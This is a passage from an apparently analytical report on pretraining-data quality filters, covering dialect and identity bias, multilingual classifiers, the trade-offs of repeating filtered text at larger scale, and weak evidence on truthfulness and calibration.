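| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 0.1 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 0.2 |
| Western Europe | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| Eastern Asia | 3.0 | 82.2 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| Central America | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 | 0.4 |

Almost all the large gaps come from the Shutterstock list. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and Western Europe far more often than Central America.

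Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the percentages don't show how often the filters flag sentences about a group. If the filters flagged 10 of 1,000 sentences about one region, 9 of them because of the word list, the list's flag rate for that region would be 90%. If they flagged 200 of 1,000 sentences about another region, 100 of them because of the list, its rate would be only 50%, although it had flagged about 11 times as many sentences about that region.

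The published figures also don't quite fit that description. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, each row should add up to at least 100%, but the row for men adds up to 77%. The audit suggests that flagged sentences about women and transgender people are more likely to contain words on the Shutterstock list. But it doesn't show how much more text about them the filters remove overall, and the paper's conclusion about "epistemic erasure" depends on that.

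Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. One described how doctors scrape a wart to look at the blood clots inside. The Dolma filter had flagged it as toxic, but one student wanted to keep it as health information. The 88.5% doesn't apply to all flagged web text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students agreed on 85% of their decisions (kappa 0.46).

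### Languages other than English

The language of a page or of the rubric can also change a score. FineWeb-Edu's English scorer did poorly on Portuguese pages, and Qwen gave Arabic pages lower ratings when AlOtaibi and colleagues translated the rubric into Arabic. With a fixed threshold, lower scores for a language mean that more of its pages are removed, even if they are as useful as English ones. A developer can get training examples in other languages by translating pages that FineWeb-Edu's scorer has already scored, but these examples cover only what people wrote about in English.

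A developer can avoid some of this problem by keeping a fixed share of each language. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained a separate reference-set classifier for each language. The good examples included exam questions, instructions with answers, and conversations with chatbots. They then trained one-billion-parameter models on 119 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The last column of the table shows the change in the plain average of all tests in each language:

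| Language | Documents kept | MMLU, unfiltered | MMLU, filtered | Change in average, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10% | 30.1% | 33.1% | +1.8 |
| French | 10% | 27.1% | 29.0% | +1.2 |
| German | 10% | 27.2% | 29.4% | +0.6 |
| Arabic | 56% | 38.9% | 40.1% | +0.7 |
| Danish | 65% | Not tested | Not tested | +0.6 |

The Chinese figures come from CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. All the averages rise, but each result comes from one training run, and the Danish average covers only three tests. Some of the MMLU gains may come from selecting text that resembles the test, because the examples of good text used to train the classifiers included MMLU's own questions in several languages.

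In their experiments, Messmer and colleagues kept more of the Arabic and Danish text so that about 70 billion tokens would remain in each language. But the dataset they released, FineWeb2-HQ, keeps only 10% of the documents in each of its 20 languages, so the experiments didn't test the Arabic and Danish versions that other developers can download. If 65% of the Danish documents contain 70 billion tokens, 10% contain about 11 billion, and a long training run would have to repeat them many times.

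*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) later tested the stricter setting for Arabic. Models trained on 56% of the Arabic documents averaged 37.1%, and those trained on the top 10%, repeated about ten times, averaged 36.6%. With a classifier trained on many languages at once, the averages were 37.6% and 37.0%. Both comparisons favour the looser filter, but the evidence is weak because changing only the random sample used to train the classifier moved Arabic results by 0.3 points.

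Even in French, which has far more text, keeping 10% may be too strict. With the multilingual classifier, keeping 15% raised the average score from 40.6% to 42.1%. The biggest gain was on INCLUDE, a set of questions from local exams that cover regional as well as general knowledge. The model answered 198 of the 419 French questions correctly, up from 177. Perhaps the stricter filter had removed pages about life in French-speaking countries, but the gain is only about 1.5 standard errors. In Spanish, the same change raised the average by just 0.4 points.

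Turki and colleagues also tested whether a classifier can judge a language it wasn't trained on, which would help languages with too few good examples. They ranked French pages with a classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. Its rankings correlated at 0.88 with those of a French classifier. A language model trained on its selection averaged 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier's selection and 39.5% without filtering. The 0.6-point lead over the French classifier is no larger than the variation they found in French when they changed the classifier's random sample.

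This kind of transfer could be useful, but French is an easy case. The classifiers use embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on a great deal of French text. The study trained language models only in French, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. Its pool of good examples has over four million documents in French and fewer than 7,000 in Wolof, a West African language. Good results in French are weak evidence of how well a borrowed classifier would rank Wolof pages. Turki and colleagues also caution that the classifiers may have learned formats that many languages share, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles, rather than quality.

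Keeping a fixed share of each language doesn't protect dialects within a language. If a filter keeps the top 10% of English pages, almost all of those pages could still be in White Mainstream English.

### Is removing informal text a fault?

Educational filters are meant to select text that teaches, and few tweets or song lyrics do. If a model can learn the same facts from clearer pages, a developer loses little by removing the informal ones. A developer who also wants everyday language can add it from another source. But DCLM's corpus, the usual companion to FineWeb-Edu, wouldn't add much African American Language (AAL). Deas and colleagues found AAL in only about 0.01% of its pages, a third of FineWeb's share.

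Gururangan and colleagues argue that no filter is neutral, because any choice of good examples reflects beliefs about whose language is better, and that no single corpus suits every purpose. They ask developers to document and justify what they exclude. They add that informal writing is essential to people's lives and that deployed models will have to handle it.

Some knowledge may exist mainly in informal writing. A carer's forum post about getting a parent with dementia to take tablets could contain advice that no textbook gives, but it would score low on a grade-school rubric. None of the studies above measured how common such pages are, so it's hard to say how much knowledge a filter removes with them.

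Even when the facts in a filtered document are available elsewhere, removing text written in African American Language (AAL) leaves a model with fewer examples of the language itself. A model can learn about diabetes from a textbook, but the textbook won't teach it to understand a patient who describes the symptoms in AAL. Deas and colleagues recommend particular care to keep AAL in training data for medical and legal models, since its speakers already face unequal treatment in those fields. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in White Mainstream English, so the main benefit of keeping AAL may be that models understand it better, rather than that they write it.

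None of the three audits involved training a model on filtered text, so they can't show that removing a group's writing leads to worse answers for that group. The closest evidence they cite is a 2021 paper by Xu, Pathak and others, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. According to Stranisci and colleagues, it shows that filtering on mentions of identity can make a model work less well for the community concerned. But that work was about reducing toxic language, not selecting educational text. For FineWeb-Edu, the Paloma results show worse prediction of tweets in AAL, which makes poorer understanding plausible. To test for worse answers, researchers would have to ask models trained with and without the filter the same questions in AAL and in White Mainstream English, and check whether filtering widens the gap in answer quality between the two.

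## Do the gains last with larger models and more training?

Educational filtering still helps when a model trains on the filtered text several times, at least up to about seven passes in models of a few hundred million parameters. The advantage probably has limits, since larger models do better with looser filters, and when text is scarce enough, a large model trained for long enough does best with no filter.

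A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it:

passes = tokens in the training run / distinct tokens in the filtered text

A 15.6-trillion-token training run, as long as Llama 3's, would go through FineWeb-Edu 12 times. The looser version, with a threshold of 2, would need only three passes, but its pages score lower on average. In 2023, Muennighoff and others found that models can be trained on the same text about four times before the benefit falls well below that of new text.

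### Repeating the best German pages

*Repetition over Diversity* tests this choice in German, which has hundreds of billions of tokens of web text rather than trillions. The researchers, at Humboldt University in Berlin, trained three scorers, for educational quality, coherence and information value. The coherence scorer gives high scores to text with complete sentences, logical paragraphs and few interruptions. The information-value scorer favours unbiased, non-promotional text that explains its subject in depth.

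They trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller sets to reach that total. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Training text | Distinct tokens | Passes | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | Mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 billion | 1 | 41.10 | 33.52 | 34.35 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1 | 42.74 | 38.33 | 36.48 |
| High information value | 65 billion | 1.5 | 46.20 | 38.52 | 38.04 |
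| Educational | 33 billion | 3.0 | 50.91 | 36.49 | 38.62 |
| Passing all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 50.55 | 37.55 | 39.24 |

The educational text beat random text by 4.27 points on average, even though the model trained on it three times. About three-fifths of that gain came from the two parts of ARC. Text from the coherence filter, which was not repeated, produced half of the average gain but very little of the gain on ARC-Easy. It also did better than the educational text on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from the preceding text. Removing incoherent pages therefore seems to improve language ability in general, while the educational filter seems to mostly improve knowledge of school science.

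Combining the filters added another 0.62 points, but more than half of this came from 11 extra correct answers on OpenBookQA. With one run per set, the combination may be no better than the educational filter alone.

The researchers then tried a larger model and longer training, using the text that passed all three filters:

| Model and training length | Random text | Filtered text | Passes through filtered text | Lead |
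|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, 100 billion tokens | 34.35 | 39.24 | 3.6 | 4.89 |
| 350 million, 200 billion tokens | 34.75 | 40.16 | 7.2 | 5.41 |
| 1 billion, 100 billion tokens | 36.83 | 41.97 | 3.6 | 5.14 |
| 1 billion, 200 billion tokens | Not tested | 44.05 | 7.2 | |

The advantage of filtered text shows no sign of shrinking. Doubling the training raised the larger model's score by 2.08 points, though all the additional text was repeated. The advantage also remained after fine-tuning on instructions. When three language models graded the answers, the one-billion-parameter model trained on random text got 18.0% right, while those trained on filtered text got 24.0% after 100 billion tokens and 30.7% after 200 billion.

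The comparison slightly favours the filtered text. Each set had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and the one for the filtered text used fewer tokens per word, so 100 billion tokens of filtered text held about 13% more words. But doubling the amount of random text added only 0.4 points, so the extra words can't explain a lead of about five points.

Repeating text helps only if the filter has chosen good text. Another German set, which the company Aleph Alpha had selected for grammar and style, scored 33.14 after 4.8 passes, below random text. The researchers attribute the low score to the weaker models used to rate the set. Its documents also averaged only about 300 tokens, compared with nearly 800 in the random set, which may have lowered the score too.

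### Repetition with a larger model

The best evidence on models with more than ten billion parameters concerns the DCLM filter, a reference-set classifier. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes through the 10% of RefinedWeb documents that the filter ranked highest with one pass through all of RefinedWeb. The repeated text gave better results across several compute budgets, as long as they also raised the weight decay.

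Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step, which makes the model less likely to memorise its training text. With the usual weight decay, a model of 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.550 on a scaled average of 22 tests when all its 252 billion training tokens were new, but only 0.489 when it was trained on a tenth as much text repeated ten times. Doubling the weight decay raised the score with repeated text to 0.523, so more than half of the drop in score from repetition came from setting the weight decay too low.

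Fang and colleagues caution that their result may reverse when text is much scarcer than compute. A developer with enough compute to train on all of RefinedWeb several times would probably get a better model that way than by making dozens of passes through its best tenth.

### When unfiltered text wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested which training text gives the lowest loss when a developer can make the model as large, and train it for as long, as is useful.

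They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions:

| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Requires a few common English words, such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% |
| Removes repetitive pages | 45.3% |
| Keeps only English pages | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb: these three rules and others like them | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb, then deduplication and the DCLM classifier | 2.1% |

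They trained models with between 15 million and one billion parameters on each version, making many passes over the text and tuning the weight decay. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better with unfiltered text than with text from any of the four looser filters.

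The DCLM-Baseline filter left only about 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model of any useful size. So Mohri and colleagues also trained the models on 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb filter had left, but models trained on the unfiltered text still performed better.

They suggest that a large model can learn to treat bad text separately, so it doesn't interfere with what the model learns from good text. To test this, they added documents with their words in random order to the training data. A 330-million-parameter model trained on the original sample plus twice as much shuffled text eventually predicted ordinary text better than one trained on the sample alone. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

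False text that looks reliable should do more harm than nonsense, but it may be fairly rare. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents containing keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini classify them. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. This was a brief check of four subjects, and most of the documents it found neither supported nor contradicted the correct answer.

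None of the five filters used an educational score. The experiment also mainly measured loss rather than knowledge, averaged over text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written text. Filtering can improve test results while making a model worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the C4 part is weak evidence about knowledge. The FineWeb-Edu part is more relevant, and training on unfiltered text gave lower loss than training on filtered text there too. But the experiment didn't include a model trained on educationally filtered text, which would have had an advantage on that part. Results on ARC-Easy and two tests of everyday reasoning followed roughly the same pattern, with much more noise.

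### How much compute would that take?

The 670-million-token sample is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger ones. Because of the cost, they used only the RefinedWeb filter. The table shows roughly when unfiltered text overtook it for a one-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how often a training run of that length would repeat the filtered text:

| Sample size | Passes through unfiltered text | Training tokens | Passes through filtered text |
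|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 8 |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 23 |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 77 |

When the sample grew 15-fold, the training needed to reach a crossover grew about 150-fold. Larger models reached it in fewer passes, while an 80-million-parameter model trained on the largest sample never reached it.

The compute for a training run is roughly:

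C = 6 × M × N

From the crossovers they observed, Mohri and colleagues estimated that models trained on a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl would overtake those trained on its RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer, and cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

Two assumptions about how developers would spend the compute gave similar estimates but imply very different models. With 600 training tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on roughly 42 passes through the 240 trillion tokens. With only four passes, the model would need about 170 trillion parameters. The estimate also extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a corpus 24,000 times as large. It is stronger evidence that the crossover is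 far off than of its location. The crossover for an educational filter could be very different.

### Larger models do better with looser filters

The best retention rate starts to rise long before a developer runs out of text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the paper that introduced the BETR filter, Mizrahi and colleagues compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the Nemotron-CC corpus. The models never repeated text. The best share for the ten target benchmarks was 3% at 10²⁰ operations, 10% at around 10²² and 30% beyond 10²³. The researchers summarised the trend with a formula:

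best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

Under this formula, the best share doubles each time compute grows 16-fold. The formula assumes that developers split compute optimally between model size and training text. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer, the best share rose much more slowly. This suggests that larger models are better at learning from weak pages, which agrees with the Stanford results. The figure for 10²³ is less certain than the others because the curves were fitted to models trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations.

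Taken literally, the formula gives a share of 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the Stanford estimate of 10³⁰. But the unfiltered text differs between the two studies. Nemotron-CC is already a cleaned corpus, and almost a third of it is pages rewritten by language models, whereas Mohri and colleagues started from raw Common Crawl. A developer might reasonably stop ranking cleaned pages at a level of compute far too low to justify training on raw ones. The formula may also fail as the share approaches 100%.

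### Is compute or text the limit?

The German and Stanford results conflict less than they seem to, because the German models were limited by compute and the Stanford models by the amount of training text.

The full German corpus has about 385 billion tokens, so a model trained on 100 or 200 billion of them never ran out of new pages. Filtering helps when the number of training tokens is fixed, because each weak page takes the place of a better one. Even after all three filters, the one-billion-parameter German model had 28 distinct tokens per parameter. The Stanford model of the same size had only 0.67 before any filtering, and its training could continue for as long as repetition helped. In that case, removing a weak page only leaves more room to repeat pages the model has already trained on.

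A Portuguese experiment tested both situations with educational scores. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Curió-Edu 7B*, continued the pretraining of two English-language models. They kept pages that scored above 2.5 for either education or science and technology, which left 10 billion tokens, and trained on them twice. The scores below average more than 40 Portuguese tasks:

| Model | Unfiltered, 20 billion tokens | Unfiltered, 100 billion tokens | Filtered, 20 billion tokens |
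|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 32.88 | 34.61 | 37.57 |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 13.01 | 14.4 | 13.7 |

For the smaller model, filtered text was slightly better than unfiltered text at equal training length, but slightly worse than five times as much unfiltered text. Differences of 0.7 points could easily be noise. The larger model did better with filtered text in both comparisons. The paper reports that model's final score with filtered text as 37.57 in one place and 36.3 in another, but even the lower figure is the highest of the three results.

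Almeida and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from filtering. They tried only one threshold, so their result is consistent with the finding that larger models do better with looser filters. A looser threshold might have helped their larger model even more. Their two models also came from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the different results.

### Repeating good text more often

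A developer can repeat better pages more often, rather than just keeping or discarding each one. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that, at every level of repetition tested, this worked better than keeping only the top-ranked text and treating all of it equally.

The AI company Reflection used this approach for Beam, a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company divided English web text into 20 equal tiers using its own classifier, which scores general quality rather than educational value. For each trial run, it reduced the available text in proportion to the run's length, so that small models repeated text as often as Beam would. Otherwise, small trials would make strict filters look better than they are, because short runs would not use up the filtered text.

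The best cutoff moved from the top three quality tiers in the smallest trial to the top six in the largest ones. Reflection kept the top nine, or 45% of the tokens, for Beam because Beam's training run would be much longer than any of the trials. Beam was trained on the best text about twice. In the trials, repeating better text more often made training about 10% more efficient than repeating all nine tiers equally. Reflection treats differences below 5% as noise.

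Another option is to keep weaker text but label it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) put a quality label in front of each document. Beyond about 10²¹ training operations, models trained only on the top tier fell behind models trained on all the labelled text on both benchmarks, probably because they had used up the good text. The top-tier text was labelled too, so the labels alone don't explain the difference.

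These methods may matter most in specialist fields, where text runs out sooner. The French medical encoder was already trained for about 15 passes over its most strictly filtered pages, twice as many as in the longest German run. A lower threshold, with extra repetition of the best pages, would probably be safer for a large medical model.

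## Are models trained on filtered text more truthful and better calibrated?

There is no good evidence that educational filtering makes a model more truthful or better calibrated. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so if it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. The one study that compares confidence with and without FineWeb-Edu's filter uses a measure too noisy to show whether filtering improves calibration, and the evidence on truthfulness is even weaker.

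### A false lesson can score high

FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives points for relevance, coherence and fitness for teaching, but none for being true. Here is an invented lesson:

> Why is summer warm? The Earth travels around the Sun in an oval path. In summer it comes closer to the Sun, so we feel more heat. In winter it moves farther away. Try it with a lamp: hold your hand near the bulb, then move it back.

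The explanation is wrong because the seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. But the passage explains a school topic in plain words, stays on the subject and includes an exercise, so it earns at least 3 points on a literal reading of the rubric.

Llama might still detect the mistake and lower its rating. The scorer is less likely to, because it works from a page's embedding, and a correct lesson on the seasons would have a similar embedding. A false page could also score higher if it were written like an encyclopaedia, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Wikipedia-style rewriting raises scores.

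The filter could plausibly still favour true text indirectly, by removing advertisements and forum chatter that contain more false claims than school lessons do. But GPT-3's reference-set classifier, another quality filter, scored reliable and unreliable news outlets about equally.

Some developers include factual accuracy in their quality ratings. Garrod and colleagues rate it separately because a page can be engaging but wrong, and the general-quality prompt that Godey and colleagues used for GAPERON lists it among its criteria. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes a 0-to-5 prompt that puts misinformation in the lowest band, along with spam and marketing. Filtering with a classifier trained on the pages that Llama 3.3 70B rated 3 or higher gave an average benchmark accuracy of 51.3%, against 51.4% with the DCLM classifier. This comparison is weak evidence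 about the value of the misinformation rule, because the two classifiers differ in many other ways and the benchmarks don't measure how often a model states falsehoods.

An annotator model also has to recognise an error before it can penalise one. When Essential AI compared labels from different language models, the labels agreed least on technical correctness.

### Accuracy in Google's comparison

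The evidence on confidence comes from *The Magic Correlations*, a study by researchers at Google and EPFL. They trained models with 240 million and one billion parameters on nine mixtures of text. Each mixture drew 65%, 45% or 25% of its text from one web dataset (RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM). The rest was code and curated sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction dataset.

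The models took 20 tests in four groups: science, common sense, language inference and semantic understanding. A language-inference question gives two statements and asks, for example, whether the first implies the second. Semantic questions include whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table shows how many points higher or lower the FineWeb-Edu models scored than the RefinedWeb models:

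| Tests | 240 million, before fine-tuning | 1 billion, before fine-tuning | 1 billion, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (4) | +2.1 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Language inference (4) | +5.0 | −4.4 | +0.9 |
| Common sense (7) | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Semantic understanding (5) | +1.0 | −1.3 | −0.4 |

The science gain appears at both model sizes, consistent with the larger gains on ARC in other experiments, though fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of it in the larger model. On language inference, filtering helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one by almost as much. The paper concludes that developers shouldn't choose training text from experiments on small models alone. One of its captions says the larger model's drop in language inference persisted in weaker form after fine-tuning, but its table of scores shows a gain of 0.9 points.

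The reversal may have little to do with model size. Two of the four language-inference tests have three possible answers and the other two have two, so random guessing would average about 42%. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter models averaged between 43% and 44%. Models this close to guessing often give one answer disproportionately often regardless of the question, and their scores can change substantially if that answer changes.

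One of the four tests, CommitmentBank, has only 56 questions. A model that always answered "contradiction" would get 28 right, while one that always answered "neutral" would get 5. That 41-point difference would move the plain average of the four tests by 10 points, more than either change in the table. The advice to test filters at several sizes is sensible, but this result is weak support for it.

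### Confidence in Google's comparison

The researchers defined a model's confidence on a test as the average probability it gave to the answers it chose. For each group of tests, they then calculated the correlation between accuracy and confidence. A value near 1 means that the model was more confident on the tests where it scored higher. Each cell below gives the value for RefinedWeb, then for FineWeb-Edu:

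| Tests | 240 million, before fine-tuning | 240 million, after | 1 billion, before fine-tuning | 1 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.82, 0.68 | 0.83, 0.77 | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.85, 0.81 |
| Language inference | 0.68, −0.12 | 0.43, 0.31 | −0.26, −0.10 | 0.66, 0.42 |
| Common sense | 0.08, −0.07 | 0.11, −0.07 | −0.09, −0.12 | −0.15, −0.23 |
| Semantic understanding | −0.21, −0.08 | −0.42, −0.31 | −0.07, −0.13 | 0.11, −0.44 |

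With FineWeb-Edu, the correlation on language inference fell by 0.80 in the small model but rose by 0.16 in the large one. After fine-tuning, FineWeb-Edu's disadvantage in the small model shrank to 0.12, and its advantage in the large model became a disadvantage of 0.24. The largest drop after fine-tuning was on semantic understanding, where the large model's correlation fell by 0.55.

*The Magic Correlations* treats these figures as a stand-in for calibration and reads a negative value as overconfidence on wrong answers. But the correlation compares averages for whole tests, so it can't show how confident a model was when it was wrong. It also ignores the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, as two invented models show:

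| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, accuracy | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | |
| Model A, confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 1 |
| Model B, accuracy | 49% | 50% | 50% | 51% | |
| Model B, confidence | 51% | 50% | 50% | 49% | −1 |

Model A is overconfident by 30 points on every test but gets a perfect correlation. Model B is never more than two points out and gets the worst one possible. The usual measure, expected calibration error, avoids this by sorting individual answers into bands of similar confidence:

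calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over the bands. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 10 points.

The number of possible answers can also distort the correlation. A model with no ability at language inference that divided its probability evenly among the answers would have accuracy and confidence of about 33% on the three-answer tests and 50% on the two-answer tests, so its correlation would be close to 1. A high correlation on these tests, such as RefinedWeb's 0.68, therefore does not guarantee good calibration.

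Four tests are also too few for a stable correlation. If accuracy and confidence were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely with four tests, so one at least as far from zero as 0.68 would occur about a third of the time. Each published figure combines three mixtures, which reduces the noise, but all three were scored on the same four tests.

The study's other results suggest how large the noise is. In the large model before fine-tuning, the language-inference correlation was −0.32 with 25% code, −0.64 with 35% and 0.26 with 45%. That range of 0.90 is larger than the change attributed to FineWeb-Edu, and the correlation doesn't consistently rise or fall as the share of code increases.

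FineWeb-Edu has the lower value in 13 of the table's 16 comparisons, including all eight for science and common sense, which suggests a slight harm. But most of the differences are small, and the comparisons aren't independent, because the fine-tuned models are continuations of the earlier ones and were given the same tests. The mixtures also differ in their code, which came from StarCoder in those with RefinedWeb and from The Stack v2 in those with FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. The code could be responsible for the lower values, since DCLM's science correlations are also lower than RefinedWeb's in all four cases.

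The experiment could equally have missed a real effect of filtering, because web text made up less than half of the mixtures on average. Every mixture also contained the same kinds of curated sources, which would make the models more alike.

### How much of the web contradicts the right answer?

Filtering can make a model more truthful only if the original text contains enough falsehood to matter. In the keyword search of Common Crawl by Mohri and colleagues, GPT-5 mini found few documents that contradicted the correct answers to MMLU questions. These are the average numbers of documents per question:

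| MMLU subject | Supports | Contradicts | Related only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

In medical genetics, about 12 documents supported the correct answer for every one that contradicted it. That is reassuring for textbook facts. But Mohri and colleagues chose subjects with rare keywords, which make matching documents easier to find, and people may write fewer false things about such subjects than about diets or vaccines. The averages could also hide a few questions for which most documents were false. If the count covered all 100 questions in MMLU's medical genetics test, only 23 documents contradicted the correct answers.

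The count covers unfiltered text. The effect of a filter depends on how much it removes from each side:

new ratio = old ratio × (share of supporting documents kept / share of contradicting documents kept)

If truth has no effect on a document's score, the filter keeps equal shares of the supporting and contradicting documents, and the ratio of supporting to contradicting documents stays at 12 to 1. If a filter kept 30% of the supporting documents and 10% of the contradicting ones, the ratio would rise to about 37 to 1. But an average of only 0.84 supporting documents would remain per question, so some facts would have none.

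### Rare facts

How often a fact appears in training text strongly affects whether a model can recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined six saved versions of an OLMo model and found that the chance of correct recall rose roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency.

When a model hasn't learned a rare fact, it often gives a fluent false answer rather than "I don't know." In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) trace this partly to next-token training, which rewards likely continuations. A model asked about someone born in eighteenth-century France may answer that the person was a peasant, because many people there were. The survey also cites a study in which openly available models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in patients' records, even when the prompt included the relevant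 signs.

Filtering sharply changes how often a model sees a given fact in training. In a training run of fixed length, a fact stated on only one page either disappears or, if the page passes FineWeb-Edu's filter, appears about 11 times as often as it would without filtering. Filtering should therefore help models learn rare facts from pages that resemble lessons, but hurt their knowledge of facts found only in places such as parts catalogues or local council minutes.

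Filtering could help or hurt a model's knowledge of medical facts. Penedo and colleagues' results show that training on FineWeb-Edu lowered perplexity on Wikipedia's nutrition pages from 10.1 to 8.5 and on its public-health pages from 12.8 to 11.8, but raised it on human medicine from 12.0 to 13.4. This would fit a rubric that favours school health lessons over clinical detail, but perplexity covers every word on a page, not just the facts.

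The usual benchmarks can't show whether filtering makes models more truthful or better calibrated. None of the eight that Busa-Fekete and colleagues used to evaluate Google's filter targets rare facts or false statements. Multiple-choice tests also usually force a model to pick an answer, so they don't show whether it would otherwise have made one up or declined to give one.

SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, is closer to what is needed. According to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), OpenAI's researchers created it because leading models had begun to do too well on older quizzes such as TriviaQA. But it would probably be too hard for the one-billion-parameter models in most filtering experiments, which might answer almost no questions correctly whether or not their training text was filtered. A search found no test of rare facts or false answers that isolates the effect of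 an educational score, though one may exist.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on facts about which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They searched for these facts in web pages with low DCLM scores, the kind of text a reference-set classifier would discard. They kept 1,094 questions for which independent, authoritative sources supported both answers, and asked 32 models to answer from memory.

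The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52% of the questions and at least one to 98%, with no wrong answers added. OLMo 3 7B gave at least one for only 43%. Models were more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the less common one. Low-scoring pages can therefore contain checkable facts, but the experiment doesn't show that discarding them would make a model lose those facts, because every answer also had support elsewhere. Giving both answers also isn't the same as being truthful, since one of two published birth dates may be wrong.

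The clearest evidence that filtering can remove knowledge comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested a filter designed to do so. The filter used a list of blocked terms to remove text about dangerous biology. A model trained on the filtered text did worse on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge than one trained on the unfiltered text. To check whether the format was the problem, the researchers trained both models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's practice material, after removing any with blocked terms. The gap remained, which suggests that the filtered model lacked the knowledge. An educational filter usually thins out a subject instead of removing it, so any gap it leaves should be smaller and harder to detect.

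## How can a filter be tested and corrected before it is used?

A single score threshold keeps more of some subjects than of others. A developer can correct this by fixing each subject's share in advance and keeping the best-scoring pages in each subject. In the clearest trial, this raised the average test score by two points over FineWeb-Edu's filter alone. But it can't help if the scores rank pages wrongly within a subject. To check the ranking, a developer has to train models on the kept text and on the rejected text and compare them. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 20,000 test questions.

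### Separate thresholds for each subject

Suppose a medical corpus has 500,000 biomedical pages and 500,000 clinical pages, all of the same length. The developer wants to keep 200,000 pages, half of each kind. At a shared threshold of 3, 32% of the biomedical pages pass but only 8% of the clinical ones. The share of each subject that should pass is:

share to keep = pages wanted × intended share / pages available

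For both subjects this is 200,000 × 0.5 / 500,000, or 20%. The developer looks up the score that the top 20% of each subject reach. Say it is 3.4 for biomedical pages and 2.3 for clinical ones:

| | Biomedical pages | Clinical pages | Clinical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 500,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| Shared threshold of 3 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 20% |
| Thresholds of 3.4 and 2.3 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

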